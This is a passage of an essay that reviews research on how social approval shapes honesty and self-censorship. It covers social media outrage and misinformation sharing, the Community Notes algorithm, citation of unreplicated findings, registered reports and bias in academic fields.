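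Reports of self-censorship can themselves be expressive. Republicans in Morales and Samahita's survey were the most likely to agree that the political climate kept them from speaking. Yet among Democrats and independents, not Republicans, people with conservative views were clearly less willing to publish them than people with liberal views. Some Republicans may have used the question to complain about the climate. Or they may have had friends who agreed with them, and worried on behalf of people elsewhere.

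People who decline to speak may also have nothing they want to say. Moderates were the least willing to publish, and when Morales and Samahita asked for reasons, moderates seemed less interested in the issues and less engaged with social media. Counting all these moderates as silenced would exaggerate the pressure. Reported fear of a backlash accounted for about a quarter of the relation between opinion and willingness to publish among Democrats, a third among independents and none among Republicans.

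The experiments probably understate the difference between private and public answers, because participants who doubt the promise of anonymity will adjust their private answers to suit an audience too. The audiences also put little social pressure on participants. Braghieri's students expected about 200 unnamed people from their campus to see their answers, and Morales and Samahita's participants were deciding about a new Twitter page that their own followers were unlikely to see. Nobody in either experiment could win admirers by saying something popular, as people can when they post to followers who know them.

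## Evidence from social media

People who post online usually learn within minutes how their audience has reacted. Likes, shares and follower counts are public numbers, so users can compare a post with their earlier ones and with other people's. They get no similar score for accuracy. A correction may come days later, after readers have moved on, or never, and the user normally keeps the likes either way. In terms of the earlier calculation, the approval for a popular falsehood (*a*) is quick and almost certain, while the reward for an unpopular truth (*R*) still depends on the chance of vindication (*q*).

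The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that Twitter, now X, makes conversation something like a game by scoring it, and that users come to want the score for its own sake. Marsili (2025) takes up this argument in *How online misinformation works* but admits that it is mostly conjecture. Some evidence comes from Avram, Micallef, Patil and Menczer, who found that people were more likely to share questionable content when it already had many likes and shares (Nieman Lab, *Lots of visible likes and shares on social lead people to spread*, 2020). However, these people may have taken the high numbers as a sign that the content was true or interesting, much as some of Asch's students trusted the group's eyesight over their own.

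### Whether approval teaches outrage

Seier and colleagues simulated the users of their Bluesky network, but researchers can also check whether real users change what they post when they get more or less approval.

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a program to recognise outrage and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and half about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane.

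Twitter users who received twice as much approval as usual for expressing outrage expressed 2 to 3 per cent more of it on the next day they tweeted. The estimate controls for how often they tweeted, how many followers they had and how much approval their other tweets received. The result also held when the researchers controlled for the events of particular days. Without that control, a scandal lasting two days could have produced the whole pattern.

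The effect is small. Brady and colleagues suggest it could add up over time, but it was weaker among people who had been tweeting longer, so it would be wrong to compound it day after day. They think long-time users may have made their larger adjustments earlier.

Whatever their own politics, users also expressed more outrage when the people around them on Twitter were more politically extreme. In those networks the number of likes had less effect on outrage, perhaps because users could see from their feeds what others expected. But people choose whom to follow, and angry people may choose to follow more extreme accounts.

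To rule this out, the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network. In one version three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and in the other none did. Participants then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one. On the first choice, before receiving any likes, people who had seen the outraged network favoured outrage by about five to one, while the others leaned towards the neutral tweet. In the first experiment outrage always earned more likes, and both groups chose it more often as they went on. In the second, people who had seen the neutral network earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead.

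Participants therefore learned restraint from approval at least as readily as they learned outrage, which gives some support to Henderson's claim about local norms. But the experiments don't show how much people want approval, because the researchers asked participants to learn what the network liked and gave them an incentive to collect likes.

A tweet that condemns a real crime can be both furious and correct, so these findings show that approval changes how people speak, but not that it makes them less accurate. The researchers also did not measure what people felt. In a later Twitter survey, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how much outrage they felt about what they had just posted, and asked observers to judge the same messages. Observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. A newcomer who learns a community's norms from its feed may therefore adjust to more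 anger than its members feel.

### Sharing stories that the sharer does not believe

In *Beyond belief*, Ren, Dimant and Schweitzer (2023) used a pilot study and three experiments, with 4,128 participants in total, to test whether people will give up accuracy for approval. Participants expected most conspiracy theories to attract more likes and reactions than factual news, and they were more willing to share a theory when they expected the difference to be large enough. In one experiment, participants shared content over several rounds and saw the response each time. Those who received more approval for conspiracy theories than for factual news became significantly more likely to share the theories, even when they knew them to be false.

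This is strong evidence for Henderson's claim about what people say, and it doesn't depend on his claim about what they believe. Participants didn't have to deceive themselves before deceiving others. An online audience often has only the post to judge by, and sharing it takes one click, so sincerity has almost none of the advantages it had in the earlier inequality for self-deception. Someone who argues for the same theory over dinner every week has more reason to come to believe it.

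Users still gave some weight to accuracy, since they had to expect a large enough gain in engagement before they would share a conspiracy theory. Suppose that sharing a known falsehood bothers a user as much as 20 likes please her. She will not share a theory that she expects to earn 15 more likes than a factual story, but she will share one that she expects to earn 30 more. Brady and colleagues point out that a platform's ranking system affects how many people see a post, and therefore how many likes it receives. A platform that doubled the audience for conspiracy theories could therefore lead this user to share them without changing how much she cares about truth.

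The experiment leaves out the main reason for her to refuse, which is that her friends might stop trusting her.

### How false stories affect the sharer's standing

Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, think that most people rarely share fabricated news because they fear it would hurt their reputation. They note that during the 2016 American presidential election, 0.1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of the fake news shared on the platform.

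In the first two experiments, participants read three or four news stories from one source and rated how reliable it was and how likely they would be to pay attention to it again. The source was an invented news outlet or, for some participants who read non-political stories, an invented Facebook acquaintance. The researchers measured the difference in trust between sources that had shared three real stories and sources that had also shared a fake one. They made the same comparison between sources that had shared three fake stories and sources that had also shared a real one. The figures are points on a seven-point trust scale.

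| Stories | Trust lost by adding a fake story to three real ones | Trust gained by adding a real story to three fake ones |
|---|---|---|
| Not political | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Favouring the participant's party | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Favouring the other party | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Trust was easier to lose than to gain, and participants punished fake stories that favoured their own party as heavily as any others. If each further true story raised trust as much as the first, about three non-political ones would make up for one fake, but the experiment did not test this. People could mostly recognise the fake stories it used, since an earlier group had rated them much less accurate than the real ones, and a more convincing falsehood would do the sharer less harm.

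Altay and colleagues then asked 469 people how much money they would want to share fake stories. On average, about two-thirds asked for at least $10 to share a non-political story from their own account, and nearly as many did so for a story that favoured their party. People asked for less when the story would reach the same contacts from an anonymous account, so some of their reluctance came from concern for their own reputations, not just from concern about misinforming friends.

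In a smaller experiment with stories about COVID-19, 71 per cent of participants asked for payment to share a fake story, and 56 per cent asked for payment to share a real one. Most of the reluctance to share fake stories therefore looks like a dislike of posting news at all.

*Tribalism and Tribulations* (Lawson, Anand and Kakkar, 2023) examined pairs of Twitter users and found that people interacted less over time with those who didn't share the same false stories. Its experiments also suggested that group members penalise people who don't join in. The Twitter result could also arise because friends who are already drifting apart share fewer of the same stories. Even so, it shows why someone might share a story she doubts.

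The two findings are compatible because Altay and colleagues asked whether people would rely on a source for information, while Lawson and colleagues asked whether they would keep in touch with a person. A football fan can think his friend is very unreliable on facts and still want to watch every match with her. When a group circulates a false story, a member may lose credibility by sharing it but may lose the group's company by refusing to.

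The audience determines which loss is larger. Marsili argues that online groups can reverse the usual penalty for falsehood, because a user can easily find people who already accept a claim. Someone who offers "proof" that the earth is flat would lose credibility with most people but gain it among flat-earthers.

An invented example shows how quickly the incentive can flip. Suppose that every reader who belongs to a story's own community thinks 1 unit better of a person for sharing it, and every other reader recognises it as false and thinks 3 units worse of her. If a proportion *g* of her readers belong to the community, sharing pays when

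*g* > 3(1 − *g*), which is the same as *g* > 0.75.

With an evenly mixed audience, she loses an average of 1 unit per reader. If nine in ten readers belong to the community, she gains an average of 0.6 units per reader.

An audience does not reward people for sharing fake stories just because it has the same politics. Altay and colleagues' participants did not forgive fake stories that helped their own party, but they were judging unfamiliar sources and had no reason to treat any story as a test of loyalty. Lawson and colleagues' findings should hold where members know one another, expect to see the story passed on and notice who stays silent. Altay and colleagues' findings should hold where readers come from several groups or rely on the sharer for facts they will act on.

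Marsili also describes platform features that weaken the penalty for falsehood even when the audience is mixed. A person who reposts a claim can deny having endorsed it. When an interviewer asked Donald Trump about false crime statistics he had reposted from a neo-Nazi account, Trump answered, "All it was is a retweet." Anonymous users have no personal reputation to lose, and people with many online identities can abandon the discredited ones. Mike Adams ran more than 400 websites that spread false news, so exposing one left the others running. Readers will also catch fewer falsehoods when they face more posts than they can check.

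Other features work the opposite way. A large audience has more people who might spot a mistake, and anyone can search for an old post. Marsili counts this permanence as a pressure towards truth, and gives the example of Mark Tykocinski, who resigned as president of Thomas Jefferson University after people discovered that he had liked contentious tweets. The example fits the argument poorly because the trouble was that the tweets were controversial. A searchable record exposes an unpopular truth as easily as a falsehood, so it encourages accuracy only if people search it for mistakes.

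### Changing the buttons and the rewards

If likes pull people away from accuracy, a platform could try a different button. Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread*, tested "trust" and "distrust" buttons in six experiments with 951 people on simulated platforms.

In the first experiment, 106 people saw 50 true and 50 false posts from the fact-checking website PolitiFact and could react with any of four buttons: the usual "like" and "dislike", and the new "trust" and "distrust". Participants pressed "like" for 6 percentage points more of the true posts than of the false ones, and "trust" for 10 points more. They pressed "dislike" for 3 points more of the false posts than of the true ones, and "distrust" for 16 points more. Supporters of both parties used the new buttons more accurately than the old ones.

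The researchers then gave 288 other people the same posts to share or skip. After sharing a post, participants saw how many people had trusted, distrusted, liked or disliked it, or saw no reactions, depending on their group. They believed the reactions were live, but the numbers came from the first experiment. Those who saw trust or distrust counts shared true posts 18 percentage points more often than false ones, compared with about 8 points for everybody else. In a third experiment, 391 people saw trust and distrust counts together, like and dislike counts together, or no reactions. The difference between how often they shared true and false posts was 10 points with trust and distrust, 4 with likes and dislikes, and 1 with no reactions.

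A bigger difference between true and false posts does not have to mean fewer false ones. The averages that Globig and colleagues report imply roughly these rates of sharing:

| Reactions that participants saw | True posts shared | False posts shared |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: none | 32% | 24% |
| Likes | 37% | 29% |
| Dislikes | 40% | 31% |
| Trusts | 39% | 22% |
| Distrusts | 41% | 24% |
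| Third experiment: none | 26% | 25% |
| Likes and dislikes | 33% | 28% |
| Trusts and distrusts | 41% | 31% |

In the second experiment, people who saw trust or distrust counts shared fewer false posts than people who saw likes or dislikes, but about as many as people who saw no reactions. In the third, people who saw both trusts and distrusts shared more false posts than any other group. They also shared many more true posts, so the proportion of their shared posts that were false was lower, at about 43 per cent compared with 47 per cent for people who saw likes and dislikes. Globig and colleagues describe their scheme as reducing the spread of misinformation without reducing engagement, but in the third experiment it reduced only the proportion of shared posts that were false.

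The buttons may also have worked by informing people. A user who sees many distrusts learns that others think the post is false, which is useful even if she doesn't care what they think of her. In the second experiment, participants who saw trust or distrust counts later judged the posts slightly more accurately than those who saw likes or dislikes. Their average error was 47 on a 100-point scale, compared with 51. Rating every post at 50 would have given an error of 50, so they had not learned much. There was no such improvement in the third experiment, though there was in two replications.

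In the model in *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026), people with unreliable sources learn from others' reactions that they should stop sharing. But the model predicts that more fake news will spread when people care about their reputations than when they care about accuracy.

The new buttons might not work as well on a real platform. The people who supplied the reactions were almost evenly divided between Democrats and Republicans, and they gained nothing by misusing the buttons. Most users of a real platform have followers who lean one way, and anyone there could press "distrust" to punish an opponent for an accurate post. Simler's proposal that peers should judge one another by accuracy has the same problem.

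Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) rewarded sharing more directly. According to Popular Science's *The real reason people share so much fake news on social media*, they think the structure of online sharing matters more than poor reasoning or partisan bias, because it builds a habit of sharing things whether or not they are true. Marsili reports that when they rewarded people, for instance with money, the proportion of shared headlines that were true rose significantly and stayed higher after the rewards stopped. If habits explain much careless sharing, a temporary reward could have a lasting benefit. But someone has to know which headlines are true before rewarding people for sharing them, and the same is true of the payments in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. Researchers can meet this condition because they choose headlines that have already been fact-checked, but users see most stories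 before anyone has checked them.

Participants may also behave differently on their own accounts. *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study of vaccine and infertility claims in sub-Saharan Africa, found that 52 per cent of respondents said they were willing to share a false article on Facebook, but only 14 per cent did when given the chance immediately afterwards. Experiments that ask about intentions could therefore greatly overstate how much people share. Altay and colleagues also measured reluctance to share in a hypothetical setting.

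*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections. The experiment compared fact-checks, an extra click to confirm sharing, a prompt to consider the content carefully, and a message that made users think about misinformation. The message worked best at reducing the sharing of false news while increasing the sharing of true news. The message did not change what users' followers would approve of, so some false sharing must come from inattention, and a reminder can reduce it without changing how people win status.

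### Community Notes and agreement between opponents

X tries to avoid the problem of partisan approval with Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes to add context to posts that may mislead, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Facebook has since introduced a similar system.

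The core of the algorithm tries to predict each rating from four things:

predicted rating = average level + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The system estimates people's viewpoints from their past ratings, not from questions about their politics, so it places two people far apart if they keep rating the same notes in opposite ways. If most of a note's support comes from one end of the range, the algorithm attributes that support to the note's slant. Support that viewpoints can't explain counts as helpfulness, and a note must score high enough on helpfulness to appear.

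Suppose that 80 of 100 raters lean left and 20 lean right. Note A pleases 90 per cent of the left and 10 per cent of the right, while Note B pleases 70 per cent of each. In a simple vote, A wins by 74 to 70. The algorithm gives the two sides roughly equal weight, which removes the larger side's advantage in numbers, so B wins by about 70 to 50.

Agreement between opponents is useful evidence because the two sides have different reasons to be wrong. In a hypothetical set of notes that flatter the left, half are true and half are false. Left-leaning raters approve 80 per cent of both kinds, so their approval is no guide to accuracy. Right-leaning raters approve half of the true notes and a tenth of the false ones. Both sides then approve 40 per cent of the true notes and 8 per cent of the false ones. If notes appear only when both sides approve them, a note that appears has an 83 per cent chance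 of being true, but 60 per cent of the true notes never appear.

Studies of the real system have found a similar trade-off between accuracy and coverage. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* judged about 97 per cent of a sample of published notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, though notes on elections or wars may not be as accurate. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of submitted notes never reached the public. Many of those presumably deserved to fail, so the figure does not measure missed corrections.

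Notes also tend to come late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note reduced reposts by nearly half once it appeared, but by only about 11 or 12 per cent over a post's whole life, so roughly three-quarters of the reposts must have happened before the note appeared. A user who posts a popular falsehood can receive most of the approval for it before it is corrected.

Cross-group agreement is least informative on the questions where people have most to lose by agreeing. Suppose that accepting a certain fact would mark a right-leaning rater as disloyal, so these raters approve only 15 per cent of the true notes about it and 10 per cent of the false ones. A note that both sides approve then has only a 60 per cent chance of being true, and 88 per cent of the true notes never appear. Requiring agreement also does not filter out mistakes that both sides share. For example,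 if doctors in 1847 had used such a system, those who disagreed about everything else could have approved a note wrongly rejecting Semmelweis's claim that handwashing prevented childbed fever.

The system also gives volunteers a reason to consider whether a note will be popular. They write under aliases, which protects them from angry friends, but new volunteers have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict. This rewards accuracy when the verdict is accurate, but a volunteer who sees that one side will never accept a true note has a better chance of earning that right if she rates the note unhelpful or doesn't rate it.

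## Evidence from science and scholarship

Someone who writes an accurate Community Note gains little except the chance to write more notes. Scientists' careers depend on what other scientists think of their findings, and Henderson uses science as his example of a community where telling the truth can bring status.

In a 1942 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why science should reward true statements. He described four norms. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim without regard to who made it. Communism, by which he meant common ownership of knowledge, requires them to share their findings. Disinterestedness forbids them to bend results for their own benefit, and organised scepticism requires them to examine the evidence before they accept a claim. Merton thought scientists rarely committed fraud because rival experts would check their results,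 not because scientists were more honest than other people.

In 1957 Merton turned to how scientists are rewarded. They give their discoveries away by publishing them and receive recognition in return, from a citation to a law or unit named after them. Recognition goes to whoever was first, a rule Strevens later tried to explain, so scientists often quarrel over priority. Merton saw that this could undermine the norms of science, because people who badly want an original discovery may exaggerate or invent one. Smaldino and McElreath simulated laboratories and showed that standards can fall even if nobody does this.

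If the checking works as Merton thought, scientists should gain less from a finding that fails when others repeat the study than from one that holds up.

### Citations to findings that failed

Universities look at citations when they decide whom to promote, so citations are a rough measure of standing. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, counted the citations of 80 papers whose experiments other researchers had repeated. The papers came from psychology and economics journals and the general journals *Nature* and *Science*. A paper counted as replicated if the new experiment gave a statistically significant result in the same direction.

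By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. That is a large difference in psychology, where papers in even the leading journals averaged three to six citations a year. After the failures became public, researchers went on citing the failed papers much as before, and only 12 per cent of the later citations mentioned the failure.

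Experts had bet on the outcomes before the replications, and the papers they expected to fail also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may knowingly accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, though they could not test this.

The gap could exist without any such leniency. A reader commenting on *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, a 2024 blog post named after the paper, pointed out that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also more likely to attract attention. When only one idea in ten was true, 36 per cent of the discoveries by Smaldino and McElreath's careful laboratories were false. If half of the ideas had been true, the same methods would have made about 6 per cent of the discoveries false. To make findings on surprising ideas as reliable as those on plausible ones, reviewers would have to cut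 the false-positive rate for surprising ideas from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If they hold every paper to the same standard, the papers that attract the most attention will still be wrong more often.

The blogger also criticises the press release, which misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". Carol Ting, whose letter prompted the post, objects to sorting papers by whether one replication reached statistical significance, since a true finding can miss that threshold by chance. Another reader asked whether replicators pick famous, doubtful studies, which would by itself produce the citation gap. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy chose these three projects because they had objective rules for selecting papers, so this is less of a worry here.

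The result is also less clear within psychology. *Are studies that replicate cited more?* (2019) looked only at the psychology project and found almost no difference in citations between papers that replicated and papers that didn't. But with only 99 studies, the estimate is compatible with the papers that replicated having anywhere from a third fewer citations to 50% more.

Researchers also disagree about whether a paper loses citations after a failed replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* found little change after 95 psychology replications. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* followed 98 articles from the same project and estimated a fall of 5 to 9 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited the original study also cited the replication. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023)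 used a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate and found an average fall of 14 per cent, which grew over time. Failed replications probably do reduce citations, but by too little for the smaller samples to detect.

A 14 per cent fall in citations would not change many decisions. If a striking but false finding gets 40 citations a year and a duller true one gets 24, the false finding would still be ahead after the fall, with about 34. The people who expose mistakes don't gain much either, since replications usually attract far fewer citations than the papers they test. Retractions have more effect. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that researchers cite papers significantly less once a journal has withdrawn them. A retraction notice is attached to the paper itself, whereas a reader may never come across a failed replication in another journal.

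Citations measure how much researchers use a paper, but researchers may use a paper while privately distrusting its author. A scientist whose findings repeatedly fail to replicate could lose invitations and collaborators without losing citations, and none of these studies would detect that loss.

### Accepting papers before the results are known

Journals can also change their criteria for publication. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe one such format, the registered report, in which researchers submit their question, hypotheses and detailed methods before they have results. Reviewers criticise the plan, and if the journal accepts the revised version, it promises to publish the paper whether or not the results support the hypotheses. The researchers then do the study and submit the full paper. The journal can still reject it for departing from the plan or misinterpreting the evidence,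 but not because the results are uninteresting.

A researcher writing an ordinary paper has a reason to try several analyses and report whichever gives a positive result. Once a journal has accepted her plan, a positive result no longer makes publication more likely. Reviewers' incentives change too. *Registered Reports*, an early article on the format, points out that reviewers who dislike a finding can easily think of reasons why the study was flawed. Before the results exist, supporters and opponents of the hypothesis both want the test to be fair. Morris's listener could not promise in advance to reward accurate advice, but a journal that accepts a registered report can promise to reward a sound method, which it can judge straight away.

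Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports.

The figure of 96 per cent is too high to come from honest testing alone. If a share *t* of hypotheses are true, and studies detect 80 per cent of real effects and 5 per cent of false ones, the share of positive results should be

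0.8*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*).

Even if every hypothesis were true, the share of positive results would be only 80 per cent. If half were true, 100 studies would give about 42 positive results and 58 negative ones. To reach 96 per cent, researchers would have to publish all the positive results and only about two of the negative ones, or use flexible analysis to turn some negative results positive. The registered reports had 44 per cent positive results, which is what honest testing would produce if about half of the hypotheses were true.

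The format may not have caused the whole difference, because authors choose which studies to register. Works in Progress' *Doing science backwards* notes that more careful scientists are probably keener on the format, and that researchers may use it to retest findings they already doubt. The preprint of Scheel and colleagues' *An excess of positive results* partly addresses the second problem by excluding direct replications of earlier work, which raises the share of positive results in registered reports only to 50 per cent. Excluding replications doesn't address the first problem, because careful scientists might have reported their negative results anyway.

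Other evidence has the same weakness. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes the format, compared registered reports with ordinary articles by the same lead authors or from the same journals. Its paper, *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, calls the results preliminary and says a randomised trial would be better. The US National Science Foundation has funded such a trial, according to an award notice on HigherGov. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, a June 2026 review of studies of the format in psychology, still described the evidence as limited.

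Public research plans are much less effective when nobody enforces them. Researchers can also preregister by posting their plans online without journal review. The Transmitter's *Reexamining registered reports* describes an analysis of brain-recording research that found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports. Of the 92 that had led to published papers, only 15 fully followed their plans. Peter Clayson, who led the analysis, blames lack of time rather than dishonesty and suggests that journals find reviewers willing to compare papers with their plans.

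*The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025) examined a programme that runs survey experiments for American researchers. It found that researchers still tended not to write up statistically insignificant results, but that this tendency was much weaker than in the previous decade. This rare comparison of one community before and after its norms changed suggests that scientists will report disappointing results more often when their colleagues come to value them. However, journal rules and funding were changing while the open science movement was growing, so the movement's norms may not explain all of the change.

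Reformers can also be too eager to accept good news. The Center for Open Science's post *The reforms are working* discussed a paper that was later retracted. The post now opens with a notice of the retraction, where readers will see it.

### Judging a statement by its author's name

Merton's norm of universalism is easier to test than his other norms, because an experimenter can keep a claim the same and change the name attached to it. Javdani and Chang, in *Are Economists Ideologically Biased?*, did this with just over 2,400 economists from 19 countries. Each rated their agreement with 15 statements by prominent economists. For each statement, the researchers randomly showed each participant a mainstream economist's name, a less mainstream economist's name, or no name.

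Economists' agreement with the statements was 7.3 per cent lower when they saw the less mainstream name, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 15 statements. One statement was a criticism of "symbolic pseudo-mathematical methods" in economics. Economists agreed with it 11.6 per cent less when they saw the name of its real author, John Maynard Keynes, than when they saw Kenneth Arrow's. Yet about 82 per cent of participants said people should judge a statement only by its content. Participants on the far right were more likely to say this than those on the far left, but seeing the less mainstream name reduced their agreement with the statements by 13.3 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent on the far left.

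Javdani and Chang call the effect ideological bias, but some of it could be sensible inference. Arrow was famous for his mathematical work, so a complaint about mathematics would have been more persuasive coming from him because it went against his own interests. A name can also change what a vague statement seems to mean. An economist who reads a criticism of patents under the name of the Marxist Richard Wolff may take it as a rejection of private property in general. Even so, both kinds of inference conflict with the view of the 82 per cent who had said that the name should make no difference.

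The experiment shows that a claim's reception depends partly on its author's reputation, but it doesn't show that economists choose their own claims to please colleagues. Still, an economist who expects her peers to react this way has a reason to avoid sounding unorthodox. Javdani and Chang report that they received threats and insults from colleagues over the project and dealt with journal editors they considered prejudiced. Those editors might say they found the work unconvincing, and an outsider can't easily tell who is right.

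### Conclusions that professors keep to themselves

A scientist may also think a conclusion is true but decide not to mention it. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Cory Clark and colleagues interviewed 41 professors to identify conclusions their field treats as taboo, then surveyed 470 about ten of those conclusions. The ten included that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives and that gender bias is not the main reason for the shortage of women in science and engineering. For every conclusion, some professors were completely certain it was true and others completely certain it was false.

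Professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true reported more self-censorship, which would make the profession look more united against those conclusions than it is. Suppose 40 of 100 professors accept a conclusion and 20 of them say so, while 60 reject it and 48 of them say so. An outsider who counted the stated opinions would put support at 29 per cent instead of 40.

Almost all the professors worried about social sanctions if they stated their views. Tenure exists to protect people from this kind of pressure, but tenured professors reported as much self-censorship and fear as their untenured colleagues, including fear of losing their jobs. Yet most of the professors opposed punishing peers because of moral objections to their conclusions, and reported contempt for colleagues who petition journals to retract papers for that reason. They may therefore overestimate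 how many colleagues would sanction them. But their worry could also be justified, because a few determined petitioners can do a lot of damage while most of their colleagues stay silent.

Some of this restraint may be reasonable. A professor who leans towards a taboo conclusion on thin evidence has good reason to wait for more, and one who finds the evidence convincing may think that publicising the conclusion would hurt people for little benefit. Doubt doesn't explain the survey results well, because the most confident professors should then have been the most outspoken, and they weren't. Concern about harm could explain the results, since being sure of a conclusion doesn't make it less hurtful. The survey also relies on self-reports, and professors who felt silenced may have been keener to take part.

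*Prosocial Motives Underlie Scientific Censorship by Scientists* (Clark et al., 2023) argues that scientists often censor one another, obstructing findings for reasons other than poor quality. People tend to associate scientific censorship with governments, such as the Soviet officials who protected Trofim Lysenko's mistaken biology. Clark and colleagues argue that scientists censor not only to protect their own reputations, and so their status, but also to keep colleagues out of trouble or to spare vulnerable groups from harm.

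Motives are hard to check in individual cases. A reviewer who dislikes a conclusion can usually find a real flaw in the study, and an author whose paper deserved rejection can blame a taboo. Registered reports, in which reviewers approve the method before seeing the results, would help with both problems because reviewers can't easily call the method inadequate afterwards.

### What political opinions cost scientists

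Scientists also have a reputation with the public, which mostly cannot check their work. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked a representative sample of 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political views based on real tweets. Respondents found strong Republicans 39 per cent less credible than politically neutral scientists, and strong Democrats 11 per cent less credible. The penalties for moderate Republicans and Democrats were 9 and 7 per cent. Results were much the same in a second sample of 2,000 people.

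The penalty depended on the audience. Democrats trusted Democratic-leaning scientists about as much as neutral ones, while Republicans generally favoured moderately Republican ones. In a further task, the scientists were all economists, and the researchers separated political opinions from research on political subjects. Sharing such research could itself raise or lower an economist's credibility, depending on whether it suited the audience's politics. A scientist can therefore lose standing outside the profession for reporting a finding, even if the finding is sound.

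Some of the penalty may be fair. Someone who posts fierce partisan messages may let her politics affect her research, and readers who can't check the research have reason to be wary, as Morris's policymaker was of a possibly biased adviser. The experiment can't show whether the penalty was the right size, because the academics were invented and had no record of being right or wrong.

Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiment showed. Many said they hesitated to share political views, though they thought it more acceptable to speak about subjects within their expertise. Even so, 44 per cent of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter took a side on at least one of five political issues between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7 per cent of other American users. Those who did may care more about the approval of colleagues and followers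 than about the wider public's trust, or they may think the issues matter enough to accept the penalty.

### How quickly fields expose errors

Merton's account implies that status should follow truth most closely in fields where others can soon expose a mistake. Physicists can sometimes expose one within weeks. In March 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and by May most physicists had rejected the claim because many laboratories had failed to reproduce the result. The claim was also important enough to be worth checking, whereas a routine finding in the same field might go unchecked for years.

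Social scientists usually wait a long time to learn whether their findings replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, reports attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Forty-nine per cent succeeded by the usual standard, a significant result in the same direction as the original.

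| Field | Papers tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63% |
| Political science | 15 | 52% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% |
| Business | 36 | 47% |
| Economics | 24 | 43% |

The differences between fields could be due to chance. The overall rate also depends on how success is defined, ranging from 29 to 75 per cent across the 13 definitions Tyner and colleagues applied.

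A low replication rate doesn't prove that scientists have chased status at the expense of truth. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) argues that replication rates can stay low even if journals publish every result and nobody manipulates an analysis. If a study only just reaches statistical significance and its estimate is exactly right, a repeat of the same size will reach significance only half the time. That explains few of the failures here, because most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, so the original papers had tended to overestimate effects. Journals that prefer significant results will publish exaggerated estimates even if every author is honest.

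Fields differ in how easily outsiders can check a paper's calculations. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that data were available for only 24 per cent of 600 papers, so Merton's norm of sharing was weak overall, though economists and political scientists shared more than others. Reanalysts got at least approximately the same result for 91 per cent of papers when both data and code had been shared, but for only 38 per cent when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Sharing does not explain the whole difference, because careful researchers may be more willing to share and rebuilding a dataset introduces new mistakes.

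Economics did well when others repeated papers' original analyses, but badly when they tested the findings on new data. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* estimates that repeating the analysis gave the same result for 70 per cent of economics papers and 25 per cent of education papers, though education had the highest rate of replication in new data. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that making one kind of error easy to catch does little to prevent others. *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* describes a growing number of journals with data editors, who run authors' code before publication. These checks give economists a strong reason to make sure their code works, but no new reason to doubt that their findings hold in other data.

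Philosophy papers are not tested by replication. In *Against Publishing Without Belief* (2024), the philosopher Rima Basu argues that philosophy journals now do two jobs that conflict. They are supposed to pick out what is worth reading, but universities also use publications to decide whom to hire and promote. She says this gives young philosophers a reason to send out as many papers as possible and make each seem more original than it is. Scientists face similar pressure. Basu cites a study of medical and biological abstracts that found positive words such as "novel" and "groundbreaking" became 880 per cent more common between 1974 and 2015. Researchers may have been exaggerating, or they may have begun to use words like "novel" more loosely.

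Basu proposes that authors should believe, or at least be committed to, what they argue for in print. This would discourage people from defending a position just because it might get published. Someone could still develop a theory she thinks is probably wrong, as one of Kitcher's chemists might, as long as she says so. But this norm can't help much if von Hippel and Trivers are right that people come to believe what it suits them to say, because a philosopher who has convinced herself of a publishable view would already satisfy it.

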